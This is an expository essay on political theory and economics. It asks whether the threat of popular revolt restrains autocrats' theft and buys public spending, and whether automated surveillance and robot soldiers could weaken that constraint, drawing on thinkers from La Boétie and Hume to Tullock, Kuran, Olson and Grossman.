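# Popular revolt as a constraint on autocrats, and whether automated surveillance and force could weaken it

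## The few who rule and the many who could revolt

In an autocracy, one person or a small group rules a population that may number many millions and cannot vote them out. If enough people rose at once, they could seize the palace and the ministries, and probably the barracks, but they seldom rise. Political writers have wondered for almost five centuries why so many people obey so few. In recent decades, economists and political scientists have also asked whether autocrats steal less from the population and spend more on it because they know it could rise. The threat of revolt is the chance of such a rising, which a ruler weighs even when nobody has made a threat. Facial recognition software and armed machines that need few human operators bear on both questions, because a ruler who had them might have less to fear.

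Étienne de La Boétie was a French student of about eighteen when he wrote *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, one of the earliest treatments of the puzzle, probably in 1548. It circulated in manuscript until French Protestants printed it in the 1570s to stir up rebellion. La Boétie understood why two men, or even ten, might fear one, but not why a million would serve a single man, who was often the most cowardly in the nation. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so his subjects must supply the others he uses to spy on people and beat them. La Boétie concluded that the tyrant would fall if his subjects merely stopped supporting him, without anyone having to attack him.

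That makes freedom look very easy to win, and La Boétie spent much of the essay explaining why people do not take it. He argued that people born under a tyrant think their condition natural, and that feasts and games keep them quiet. But he thought domination depended mainly on a chain of people who profit from it. Five or six people have the ruler's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under the six, and six thousand under the six hundred, governing provinces or handling money, and so on down until perhaps millions have some small stake in the tyranny. Almost as many people then gain from it as would welcome liberty, and the ruler uses some of his subjects to subdue the others.

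About two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar argument in *Of the First Principles of Government*. Force is always on the side of the governed, he argued, so rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. By opinion he meant three kinds of belief. People believe that government benefits society, and that their own is about as good as any other they could easily get. They believe that those in power have a right to it, which they tend to grant to any government that is old enough. They also believe in a right to property.

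Hume argued that fear of a tyrant can strengthen an authority that already exists, as hope of reward and affection can, but cannot create one. A tyrant's own strength threatens only the people near him. Anyone further away who fears him really fears the people who will carry out his orders, and those people must have some reason of their own for obeying, or others must at least suppose that they do. Since this supposition can be enough, a government can last for years because each subject wrongly guesses that the rest are content.

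Hume also noticed that a ruler depends on different people in different ways. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, against their inclination, but he had to lead his mamluks (the slave soldiers of Egypt) or his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion". Either the unarmed majority or the armed minority can bring a ruler down, and what keeps one in check may not restrain the other.

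### Revolt, coup and the ruler's two tools

La Boétie thought palace guards protected rulers poorly. The archers at the gate, he wrote, turn away the ragged and unarmed but let in the well-armed men who could carry out a plot, and more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, by the political scientist Milan Svolik, builds a general account of dictatorship on the same division between the people and those close to power. Svolik starts from Aristotle's warning that oligarchs may fall out with the people and also among themselves.

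A revolt comes from the population, as in Svolik's example of Romania in December 1989. After nearly a decade of shortages, riots broke out in the town of Timişoara, and the dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him and demanded that he step down. When promising higher salaries did not help, he ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest. A military court tried him summarily, and soldiers shot him.

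Svolik defines a coup as the forced removal of a ruler by any member of the regime, as when Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev at the head of the Soviet Union in 1964. Coups are usually the work of army officers, though Brezhnev's was not. Insiders and rebels also tend to want different things. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) distinguish the rival who seeks office under the existing rules from the mass movement that seeks to replace those rules. (They also name foreign enemies as a danger, which has its own literature.) A coup may replace the ruler without changing anything for the population, so a ruler's fear of his colleagues and his fear of popular revolt need not push policy in the same direction.

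A ruler can use two tools against the population, repression and co-optation. Repression means stopping opposition by force or punishment. It is targeted when police arrest a strike's organisers, and indiscriminate when troops fire into a crowd. Co-optation means buying acquiescence with benefits, which may be as broad as a food subsidy or as narrow as a cabinet seat. Most rulers use both, and Svolik gives the example of Syria in 2011. As uprisings spread through the Middle East, but before any large protest had reached Syria, Bashar al-Assad's government froze electricity prices, raised heating oil subsidies and increased public workers' salaries. Protests still broke out in March, and by late April the government was imprisoning activists and shooting at demonstrators.

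Co-optation is an old practice, and La Boétie despised it. When the Lydians of Sardis rebelled, he relates, the Persian king Cyrus did not want to sack so fine a city or pay for an army to hold it, so he opened brothels, taverns and public games there and never had to use force against them again. Roman emperors handed out wheat, wine and small coins, and La Boétie scorned the crowd for cheering without noticing that the emperor was returning part of what he had taken from it. He was right about where the money came from, and a ruler who funds benefits out of taxes has less left to keep.

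An autocrat who relies on soldiers to put down a revolt makes a coup easier, because those soldiers can also overthrow him. Svolik calls the lack of popular consent the "original sin" of dictatorships, and because of it, they all still need some force.

### What a ruler takes and what he provides

Some rulers use the state to enrich themselves, a form of rule called kleptocracy. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, describe kleptocrats as personal rulers who expropriate their citizens' wealth and spend it on their own glory or consumption. Three of the best-known are Suharto of Indonesia, Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire. The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International estimated that they took up to $50 billion between them, which equalled a year of Western aid according to the Mail & Guardian's *Suharto,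 Marcos head corruption table* (2004).

Public goods are benefits that reach everyone in a place, such as order, roads or schools. If a government drains a marsh to get rid of mosquitoes, its opponents benefit as well as its supporters. Private goods, such as import licences or immunity from prosecution, go only to chosen people.

Which of the two a ruler supplies depends partly on whom he has to please. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, used the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power. Every adult could vote in Iraq under Saddam Hussein, but his winning coalition was the Republican Guard and his Takriti kinsmen. If enough of them had gone over to a rival, he would have fallen, regardless of how the rest of the country felt.

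The size of the coalition matters because of a piece of arithmetic, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write out. Suppose a ruler supplies an amount *g* of public goods at a price *p* per unit, and gives private goods worth *z* to each of the *W* members of his winning coalition. His total cost is

*pg + Wz*.

Each additional supporter adds to the cost of private goods but not to the cost of public goods. Sixty million dollars would give sixty generals a million dollars each but sixty million voters only a dollar each, so a ruler who depends on those voters would do better to build hospitals. A ruler with a small coalition can therefore keep its support cheaply with private goods. After paying for public and private goods (*pg + Wz*), he can spend the remaining revenue as he likes, and Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and their co-authors identify this remainder as the opportunity for kleptocracy.

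On this reasoning alone, most people living under a small coalition could expect very little, because they are not in *W* and a ruler does not lose office by neglecting them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give two reasons why a ruler might still provide for them. Healthy and educated people produce more, which leaves more to tax, and people outside the coalition can rebel. A ruler who fears a revolt may supply more public goods to appease people, or he may take away those that help a discontented population organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly.

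### The claim in three steps

An argument about machines and autocracy builds on these ideas. It has three steps:

1. Fear of revolt restrains a ruler's theft and buys social spending for the ruled.
2. That fear depends on ordinary people, both those who might march and those whom the ruler must order to shoot.
3. Machines that watch and shoot could remove the dependence.

The threat of revolt can restrain a ruler even when nobody revolts. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, point out that revolutions may matter "off the equilibrium path", a game theory term for moves that nobody makes because everyone can foresee the result. For example, a ruler who considers doubling the price of bread may leave it unchanged because he expects riots. No riot follows, so a historian may see no sign of the crowd's influence. Egorov and Sonin add that a ruler who cannot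 repress the opposition has to distribute resources or give way on policy. How much he steals and spends therefore depends partly on how easily he can repress.

How easily he can do so depends in turn on other people's willingness to obey and serve, which writers on the subject call consent. Consent in this sense can come from any motive and does not require approval. A conscript who loathes the president but fires when an officer tells him to is consenting, and so is a clerk who stamps deportation orders because the job comes with a flat. An unpopular ruler may therefore have plenty of consent. Svolik uses the word differently in his remark about original sin, where he means that the majority never agreed to the regime. Usually, people obey and serve such a regime even though the majority never agreed to it.

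In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) applied the idea to armed force. She argued that governments had always had far better weapons than their subjects, but that this advantage lasted only as long as soldiers and police would use them. She was replying to theorists who had argued since the start of the century that governments' growing firepower was making revolution less likely. Even a totalitarian ruler, she wrote, needs secret police and informers. Slaves outnumbered their masters, she added, and the masters controlled them less through weapons than through solidarity with one another. She reserved the word "power" for this capacity to act together, and held that violence could destroy power but never produce it.

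She made one exception, for "robot soldiers", which would eliminate the human factor and might conceivably let one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased. Only that development, she argued, could reverse the order of things she had described. This was a thought experiment in 1969, but in *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2013), Roger Berkowitz argued that drones were bringing it closer to reality.

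The argument now covers both the eyes and the arms that La Boétie said a tyrant gets from his subjects. Automated surveillance means using software to watch and identify people, with few human watchers. Automated coercion means force or arrest by machines that need few or no humans to agree to each act. A ruler who had both might know who was planning to march before they set out, and would not have to wonder whether his soldiers would fire on them. If fear of protesters and soldiers had kept him from taking public money and made him fund clinics, he could then take more and provide less.

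Each step in this argument is open to doubt. Fear of revolt may never have made rulers take less, in which case the population has less to lose from automation than the argument assumes. Or rulers may come to depend on other people instead of soldiers. Berkowitz conceded that somebody must still build, program and maintain a drone, though he thought an electrician would find that work far easier to justify than a soldier would find killing.

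## Why people seldom revolt and why rulers fear it anyway (1971–1998)

Hume traced some obedience to subjects' wrong guesses about one another. The economist Gordon Tullock described a harder problem in *The paradox of revolution* (1971). Even if every subject hates the ruler and knows that all the others do too, each may still do better by staying at home. A better government is a public good, so people who hid during the fighting enjoy it as much as those who fought. Tullock was applying to revolt an argument that another economist, Mancur Olson, had made about groups in general in 1965.

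### The case for staying at home

Let *G* be what a new government would be worth to one citizen, and *p* the chance that a revolt succeeds without her. If she joins, that chance rises by a small amount *d*. She might also gain something for herself, such as a post under the new rulers, or she might go to prison or die. Call the private reward *R* and the harm *C*, each already multiplied by its probability. In a simplified form of Tullock's comparison, staying at home is worth

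*pG*

and joining is worth

*(p + d)G + R − C*.

*pG* appears on both sides and cancels out, so she gains by joining only if *dG + R* is greater than *C*. In a city of a million people, *d* might be one in a million. If a new government were worth ten years' wages to her, *dG* would be a little over a minute's pay, which she has to weigh against the risk of being shot.

On this reasoning, people who revolt expect to gain office or plunder, or think they are in little danger. Tullock later observed that even very inefficient regimes, such as those in Albania and North Korea, tended to survive as long as their elites stayed united.

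This poses a problem for the claim that fear of revolt restrains theft. A ruler who steals twice as much makes a new government more valuable to everyone, which raises *G*, but *G* barely affects anyone's decision to join a revolt. Apolte (2016) re-examined Tullock's argument in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship* and agreed on this point. He concluded that reasoning strictly from individual choices gives no consistent relation between how deprived a population is and how likely it is to overthrow its rulers. He thought Tullock had overlooked situations in which joining takes very little effort or risk, where people can bring about a revolution without intending to.

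The chance of making a difference is not always tiny, either. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, imagined ten people, at least three of whom must revolt to bring down the regime. A new regime is worth 1 to each of them. Each knows only her own cost of joining, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Her participation decides the matter if exactly two of the other nine join, and she joins if the chance of that is greater than her cost. If everyone joins when their cost is below some cutoff *c*, the cutoff has to satisfy

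*36c²(1 − c)⁷ = c*.

Three cutoffs do so: 0, about 0.036 and about 0.282. With the first, nobody ever revolts. With the second, a revolt succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, and with the third, about 57 per cent. The costs and benefits are the same in all three cases, and only the ten's expectations of one another differ. Lohmann granted that crowds of tens or hundreds of thousands are harder to explain this way, because one person will almost never be decisive in them.

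### Hidden opinions and the ten-person example

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran kept Tullock's assumption that people ignore their own effect on the outcome, but added that most of them dislike pretending. In his model, a person choosing which side to take in public weighs her reputation and her integrity. Reputation covers the rewards and punishments for taking a side, which depend on how many others have taken it. She loses some integrity whenever she professes a view she does not hold. While the opposition looks weak, reputation usually matters more, and people cheer for a ruler they detest. Kuran called this preference falsification. Under an autocrat, it mostly means hiding one's opinion of the regime because showing it is dangerous.

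Integrity also explains, as Tullock's comparison does not, why the Shah of Iran's supporters acted differently from one another as he lost ground in 1978. Many went over to Ayatollah Khomeini, but not all at once, and a few stayed loyal at great risk even after the Shah had fallen. In Kuran's account, those who liked the Shah most found it hardest to pretend otherwise.

As an opposition grows, joining it becomes safer. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before they will join. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) gives an example of ten people whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests whatever the others do, but makes up only 10 per cent of the population. Everybody else needs at least 20 per cent, so nobody follows and the other nine appear loyal.

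Now suppose an official humiliates one of the two people with a threshold of 20, and her threshold falls to 10. She joins the first protester, bringing protest to 20 per cent, which is enough for the other person with a threshold of 20 to join. Three protesters make 30 per cent and bring in a fourth, and each new protester brings in one more until nine of the ten are protesting. Only the person with a threshold of 100 stays at home. Protest has risen from 10 to 90 per cent, although the average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46 per cent.

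A population can also be much angrier than this and stay quiet. If all nine followers had thresholds of 20 per cent, the average would be only 18 per cent, but protest would still stop at one person. Kuran cited David Snyder and Charles Tilly's study of France between 1830 and 1960, which found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence.

Kuran's 1989 paper includes a measure of how vulnerable a seemingly calm country is to revolt, called its revolutionary potential. Where nobody opposes the ruler openly, this is the share of people who would end up in opposition if a revolt took off, minus the share that people must expect to see in opposition before it does. If a revolt starts once people expect 20 per cent to be in opposition, and everyone eventually joins, the potential is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. If the revolt needs an expectation of 50 per cent to start and would stop growing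 at 80, the potential is 0.3. Kuran gives a lieutenant stationed in the capital more weight than a peasant in a remote district, so a small but influential part of the population can carry out a revolution.

### Surprise, and the Mondays in Leipzig

Kuran asked why revolutions surprise even people with every reason to expect them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Khomeini told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Lenin predicted in Switzerland in early 1917 that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia, but the Tsar fell within weeks. The police can follow known dissidents, but in the ten-person example, the people who turn a protest into a revolution have done nothing until the day they join it. After the revolution, they stop hiding their grievances, and historians find so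 many causes that the outcome looks inevitable.

East Germany is the best-known case. Lohmann recounts that the regime violently put down a revolt of half a million people in June 1953, and that mass demonstrations were then unheard of for 36 years. From 25 September 1989, people in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row. On 9 October, at least 70,000 marched although the state had brought more than 8,000 security personnel into the city, and the security forces did not fire. On 6 November, more than 300,000 marched. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

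A crowd of that size protects the people in it, and others can learn from it. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 as a source of information about the regime. Each East German had some experience of how bad the regime was but could not tell how many others had the same experience. When people risked arrest to march, those who stayed at home learned that discontent was more widespread than they had thought.

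In Lohmann's theory, a march changes opinion to the extent that its turnout differs from what people expected, so a small march can have a large effect and a huge one can disappoint. People also learn more from a crowd of moderates than from a crowd of extremists, because everyone already knows that extremists hate the government. The theory helps to explain why the Leipzig marches later dwindled, since by then people had little left to learn from them. That decline is puzzling if people simply join whenever enough others do.

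Some historians doubt that the crowds mattered much. In *Uncivil Society*, Stephen Kotkin argues that the communist establishment brought down its own system, and that outside Poland the focus on the opposition is misplaced. He compares East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that collapsed in a bank run. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected to this as stridently revisionist. Kotkin's comparison is still similar to Kuran's argument, because depositors in a bank run also act on what they expect other depositors to do.

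### Do people join when others do?

Thresholds can explain what happened in Leipzig, but they could have explained a quiet autumn equally well. Nobody measured them beforehand, so they can be assumed to have been low enough if a protest spread and too high if it fizzled out. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), a critique of such theories and of their use to explain the Arab uprisings, describes how sensitive the models are. The same event can set off a mass protest in one population and come to nothing in another that is almost identical. Kuran complained that after any revolution a writer with a little imagination can make it fit almost any social theory, and this applies to his own theory too.

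Kuran accepted that nobody could use his theory to forecast a particular revolution, and in 1991 he predicted that revolutions would go on surprising the world. He made the same case to other social scientists in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). Kuran and Romero gave the same reason in *The Logic of Revolutions* (2019), that much of what decides whether a person joins a protest is unobservable. A run of correctly forecast revolutions would count against this view. But continued surprises would do little to distinguish Kuran's theory from others that cannot forecast revolutions either. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports computer simulations designed to test whether Kuran's model can explain why revolutionary cascades are possible but rare. These simulations cannot settle whether real people behave as the model assumes, because simulated people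 follow the rules a programmer gives them.

*Strategic Interdependence in Political Movements and Countermovements* describes an experiment in Germany that came closer to testing it. Researchers changed what potential participants believed about the turnout at two right-wing rallies and at the left-wing counter-rallies. ECONtribute, a research institute, quoted one of the team as saying that people reacted differently depending on their political camp. So expectations about others do affect people, but bigger crowds do not seem to attract more people as a general rule. The experiment also took place in a democracy, where marchers do not expect soldiers to shoot them. Under a dictator, much of the reason people wait for others to join is that a larger crowd is safer.

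The Leipzig crowds seem to have grown because people joined once others had. They could equally have grown because marching became safer after the security forces held back on 9 October, in which case people might have come regardless of how many others they expected to march.

In late 1990, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig, and a large percentage said they had believed that their own actions made a difference. If so, Tullock and Kuran were both wrong to assume that people ignore their own effect on the outcome. Opp concluded that the protesters had overestimated their influence. Lohmann objected that by 1990 they all knew the protests had succeeded, and might have answered differently after a failure. Opp replied that survey data were still better evidence of the protesters' attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions and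 no empirical input. Hindsight is a serious problem with the survey, but Lohmann's ten imaginary people are no evidence of what anyone in Leipzig believed. There is fair evidence that people take one another into account before they protest, but much less that each of them has a fixed threshold.

### The dictator's dilemma

A ruler can't tell whether a cheering crowd supports him any better than anyone else can, and fear of his police makes the cheering less reliable. In 1998, the economist Ronald Wintrobe used the term "dictator's dilemma" for the problem that the more a ruler represses, the less he learns about who opposes him. Wintrobe concluded that a dictator has more to fear as his power grows. In 1968, tens of thousands of Romanians cheered Nicolae Ceauşescu in Palace Square when he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia. He seems to have expected a similar welcome in December 1989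 from the crowd that turned on him.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, put the argument into a model and found that Wintrobe's conclusion does not always follow. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both think he is popular with probability *p*. A popular ruler always hears praise. An unpopular one hears praise with probability *q*, which rises with repression because frightened people pretend. After hearing praise, both sides put the chance that he is popular at

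*p / (p + (1 − p)q)*.

The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. This always saves him but has a cost, which is lower in a more repressive state because the forces are already on the payroll. The opposition decides whether to challenge him, and wins only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised. (If he hears no praise, everyone knows he is unpopular, and he mobilises.)

Suppose that *p* is 0.4, that holding power is worth 1, and that the opposition gives up 0.3 to mount a challenge. The opposition will then challenge a ruler who has not mobilised if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that he is unpopular. The figures below are illustrative.

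| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler hears praise | Chance that a praised ruler is popular | Cost of mobilising | What happens after praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.9 | He does not mobilise, and nobody challenges him |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.6 | He does not mobilise, and the opposition challenges him |
| High | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.1 | He mobilises, and nobody challenges him |

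The moderately repressive ruler is the one who risks being overthrown. If holding power is worth 1 to him, making himself safe would use up 0.6 and leave him with 0.4. He gambles instead, because he then keeps the full value with a probability of 0.57. The most repressive ruler knows even less about his subjects, but he can use force so easily that he does so whether or not he needs to. His ignorance leads him to waste some effort but does not endanger him.

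A ruler can also hold a partly rigged election. Gehlbach and colleagues show that the best such election for the ruler is one that a popular ruler always wins, and that an unpopular ruler wins by fraud as often as possible while the opposition still believes the result. With the medium figures, this raises the ruler's chance of survival from 57 to about 82 per cent. Digital surveillance is a newer way to find out what people hide.

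### Spending as insurance

In that model, a ruler who hears praise can mobilise or gamble, with or without an election. He could also try to make people less inclined to revolt, but this is more expensive if he does not know whom to win over. If he knew that one of Kuran's ten people was about to lower her threshold from 20 to 10 per cent, he could give a job to her alone. Because he cannot tell her apart from the others, he has to provide something that reaches all ten, such as cheaper bread or a clinic, to be sure of reaching her.

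Suppose a benefit costs *b* per person in a population of *N*, it lowers the chance of an overthrow by *r*, and staying in office is worth *V* to the ruler. Providing it to everyone is worthwhile for him if *Nb* is less than *rV*. If he could identify the *m* people whose defection would start a revolt, he could get the same protection for *mb*, and everyone else would lose the benefit. Kuran's model has no budget, so this is an inference from his reasoning.

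The ruler also has to make concessions before he sees any sign of trouble. As the demonstrations grew in 1978, the Shah abolished the Women's Ministry and jailed some of his former ministers, but this did not help him. Kuran argues that a government cannot change course fast enough once opinion turns, and that nobody would believe it if it tried.

Building clinics as insurance against revolt makes sense for a ruler only if private opinion affects what people do. In Tullock's comparison, it hardly does. A clinic lowers *G*, making a new government slightly less attractive, but *G* would not have brought anyone onto the street anyway. In Kuran's model, a contented person finds it easier to keep supporting the ruler in public, so the clinic raises her threshold for joining a revolt.

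The ruler must also believe that he is in danger, and many rulers overthrown by revolutions did not. Louis XVI thought the middle class was his strongest support, and as late as June 1978 the Shah thought the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe. But Kuran suggests that rulers who came to power through a revolution remember how quickly support for their predecessors crumbled, and that this is a major reason they turn to repression and indoctrination, even against people who risked their lives for the revolution. A ruler who fears hidden opponents may therefore spend money on police instead of clinics, if police are the cheaper way to keep people from revolting.

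## How the threat of revolt limits what a ruler takes (1993–2004)

A ruler who does not fear his subjects may still leave them part of what they earn, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing. Olson (1993) built a theory of autocracy on this point in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, and very little of the theory depends on revolt. Other economists and political scientists added the danger of overthrow but disagreed about whether it makes a ruler take less, take more or hire soldiers instead.

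### The stationary bandit

Olson got the idea from reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, including the large force of the roving bandit White Wolf. Most people there seem to have preferred Feng to the roving bandits. This puzzled Olson, since Feng robbed them continually while a roving bandit soon left.

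Olson argued that people in the path of roving bandits have little reason to plant or build anything. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a regular share and leave the rest, and people then produce more for him to tax. Olson called such a ruler a stationary bandit and compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

A stationary bandit also pays for public goods that raise output. If he receives a third of any increase in national income, he keeps spending until another dollar would raise that income by less than three dollars, because he would then get back less than he spent. He stops there even though more spending would still benefit his subjects.

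Olson's autocrat chooses the tax rate that raises the most revenue. Above that rate, people work and invest so much less that revenue falls. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1998, first published in 1996) puts this argument into a formal model and compares the autocrat with a ruling majority. The majority takes less because its members also earn incomes, which shrink when taxes discourage production. In Olson's example, the last dollar of tax reduces national income by three dollars. An autocrat who takes a third of that income loses a dollar of revenue for the dollar he collects, so he breaks even. A majority that takes the same share in tax and earns another third of national income also loses a dollar of its own earnings, so it would choose a lower rate.

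### The tax base and the threat of revolt

If a country's output is 100(1 − *t*), where *t* is the tax rate, the ruler collects 100*t*(1 − *t*) and the people keep 100(1 − *t*)².

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler takes | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 |

A ruler who fears nobody taxes his subjects at 50 per cent, which leaves them 25. Suppose that they could revolt and would expect to end up with 36, after allowing for the fighting and the chance of failure. If he leaves them less than that, they revolt, so he can tax at most 40 per cent. If revolt were worth 49 to them, he could tax at most 30 per cent. If it were worth only 20, the threat would not change the tax rate, because he already leaves them 25 out of self-interest.

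The tax base and the threat of revolt are therefore separate limits on what a ruler takes. The tax base protects people only as long as their work funds the government. A ruler who lives on oil revenue loses little if the rest of the country is too poor to produce anything. The threat of revolt can protect people even then, but it weakens if repression becomes cheaper, as it might if machines replaced soldiers.

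When the threat of revolt holds this ruler's tax rate to 30 per cent, he loses 4 in revenue and the people are 24 better off. His loss is small because revenue changes very little with the tax rate near its peak. He would pay at most 4 to remove the threat, so if the soldiers and informers he needs cost more than that, he does better to keep taxes low. People can therefore lose a great deal when repression becomes slightly cheaper, even though the ruler gains little.

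The same distinction applies to what a ruler spends. Hausken and Ncube's model of the Arab uprisings, in *Incumbent policy, benefits provision, and the triggering and spread of revolutionary uprisings* (2017), covers only the benefits a ruler provides to make revolution less likely. It leaves out the public services that Olson's dictator would provide anyway because they raise output. If benefits had no effect on the likelihood of revolution, the ruler in the model would provide none, a case Hausken and Ncube interpret as extreme repression.

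The example also assumes that people know how much the ruler takes. Dorsch and Maarek (2012), in *Inefficient Predation, Information, and Contagious Institutional Change*, modelled workers who cannot clearly see the elite's policy or the economy's capacity. Under the threat of revolution, the elite may then choose inefficient economic institutions. For example, a ruler afraid to raise a visible tax might give his cousin a monopoly on fertiliser, and farmers might blame a poor harvest on the weather. The threat would reduce open taxation but could leave farmers worse off than the tax would have.

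A more basic objection is that the example treats the people as one person, who revolts whenever the benefits outweigh the risks. Like Tullock, Olson thought that a large population will not overthrow a ruler merely because everyone would be better off. He thought that resolute autocrats, from the first pharaohs to Saddam Hussein, had survived even when their people suffered terribly. When they fell, it was for other reasons, such as a disputed succession, and another stationary bandit often replaced them.

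Olson concluded that many autocrats, including the Roman emperors, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the Bourbon kings of France, had taxed as much as they could. If he was right, fear of revolt did not keep those rulers below the tax rate that would have raised the most revenue. But he did not estimate that rate for any of these cases, so they are weak evidence that rulers reached it. The French case also partly contradicts him, since by his account the Bourbons were taxing most heavily just before the revolution that overthrew them. The threat of revolt may have been real there, and the king may have misjudged it.

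### A ruler who may not last

Fear of overthrow can also make a ruler take more. Olson's stationary bandit restrains himself only because he expects to collect taxes for many years. If a mill is worth 100 and pays 10 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last twenty years gains more by taxing it than by seizing it, but one who expects to last two years does better to seize it. Olson argued that a ruler with no future in power behaves like a roving bandit. He thought subjects therefore had good reason to sincerely wish their king a long life, and that hereditary succession could benefit them even if the heir was foolish.

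Fear restrains a ruler only if taking less would make him safer. If his subjects will revolt over the price of bread, he may gain years by keeping it low, but cutting taxes will not give him more time if he is dying of cancer.

Even a ruler of the second kind may find that nobody trusts him. Grossman and Noh (1990), in *A Theory of Kleptocracy with Probabilistic Survival and Reputation*, showed that concern for survival can make a kleptocrat relatively benevolent, but only as far as his promises are credible. A simplified version shows why. A ruler promises to tax the harvest at a rate *t*, and people plant because they believe him. At harvest time, he can keep his word or seize the whole crop, after which nobody will plant for him again. If his chance of surviving from each year to the next is *s*, keeping his word brings him the equivalent of

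*t / (1 − s)*

whole harvests over his remaining time in office, while seizing the crop brings him one. He keeps his word only if *t* is at least 1 − *s*.

A ruler with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year can therefore credibly promise a tax rate as low as 20 per cent. If his chance is 60 per cent, he cannot credibly promise less than 40 per cent. People who would revolt at any rate above 30 per cent would then have no reason to believe a promise to stay below it, even if he meant it when he made it. In Grossman and Noh's model, the tax rate also affects his survival, so moderate taxes can make him safer and his promises more credible. The threat of revolt best restrains a ruler who can make himself fairly secure by taxing moderately, and may do harm if he expects to fall whatever he does.

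### Revolution as a contest between kleptocrats

In the tax example, revolt was worth 36 or 49 to the people because they expected to keep more under the next government. Herschel Grossman, who co-developed the model of promises, doubted that they should expect this. In *Kleptocracy and Revolutions* (1999), he treated a revolution as a fight between a ruler and a rebel leader who both want to collect the taxes.

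Grossman built on two of his earlier works. In *A General Equilibrium Model of Insurrections* (Grossman, 1991), peasant families divide their time among farming, soldiering for the ruler and insurrection in whatever way they expect to bring in the most income. A country that devotes more time to insurrection produces less. *Insurrections* (Grossman, 1995) added a potential rebel leader and distinguished risings that seize current income from revolutions that seize the state, and with it the power to distribute future income.

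In the 1999 model, chance factors, such as the rebel leader's skill at organising, determine how effective insurgents are against the ruler's soldiers. Their effectiveness determines whether a revolution occurs and how likely it is to succeed. When being the ruler is worth more, he spends more on deterring revolution, and any revolution that does occur consumes more resources.

A small contest with illustrative figures reproduces these results. Suppose that office is worth 100 to both men. The ruler spends *S* on soldiers, and the rebel leader sees this and then spends *I* on insurgents. If each unit of rebel spending is *e* times as effective as a unit of the ruler's, the revolution succeeds with probability

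*eI / (eI + S)*.

Against a clumsy rebel leader (*e* = 0.4), the ruler does best to spend 40. The leader would then lose money on any insurgents he hired, so he hires none and there is no revolt. Against a gifted leader (*e* = 1), deterrence would take the full 100 that office is worth, so the ruler does better to spend only 25. The leader also spends 25, and each has an even chance of winning. If an oil discovery raised the value of office to 200, all these sums would double.

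This ruler answers the threat of revolt with soldiers, so his subjects benefit from the threat only if it also leads him to lower taxes. Hausken and Ncube describe Grossman's ruler as choosing a tax rate that balances production, pay for soldiers and the suppression of revolution. A lower rate makes farming more attractive than joining the rebels, so he has reason to cut taxes if that keeps families on their farms for less money than additional soldiers would.

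What the people gain from revolt also depends on what happens after a victory. If they expect the rebel leader to tax at 50 per cent too, revolt is worth at most 25 to them, less whatever they lose in the fighting. The ruler already leaves them 25, so the threat of revolt no longer restrains him. The rebel leader may still overthrow him, because he can promise his own recruits a share of the plunder. In Grossman's argument, therefore, a ruler can be in serious danger of losing office and still have no reason to treat the population better.

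Replacing a kleptocrat can protect the regime. *Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies* (Dorsch and Maarek, 2015) models a ruler who makes a popular revolt more likely by extracting wealth for the elite. Citizens judge from bad times what kind of ruler they have. The elite can remove him in a coup before the citizens revolt, and since citizens know less about the new ruler, they may wait to see whether he is better.

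### Paying a small coalition

In Grossman's model, the ruler simply buys soldiers' services, but soldiers and ministers can also change sides. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, focuses on what a ruler must pay to keep such people loyal. It is the fullest statement of their selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and it is the group from which he can draw his winning coalition.

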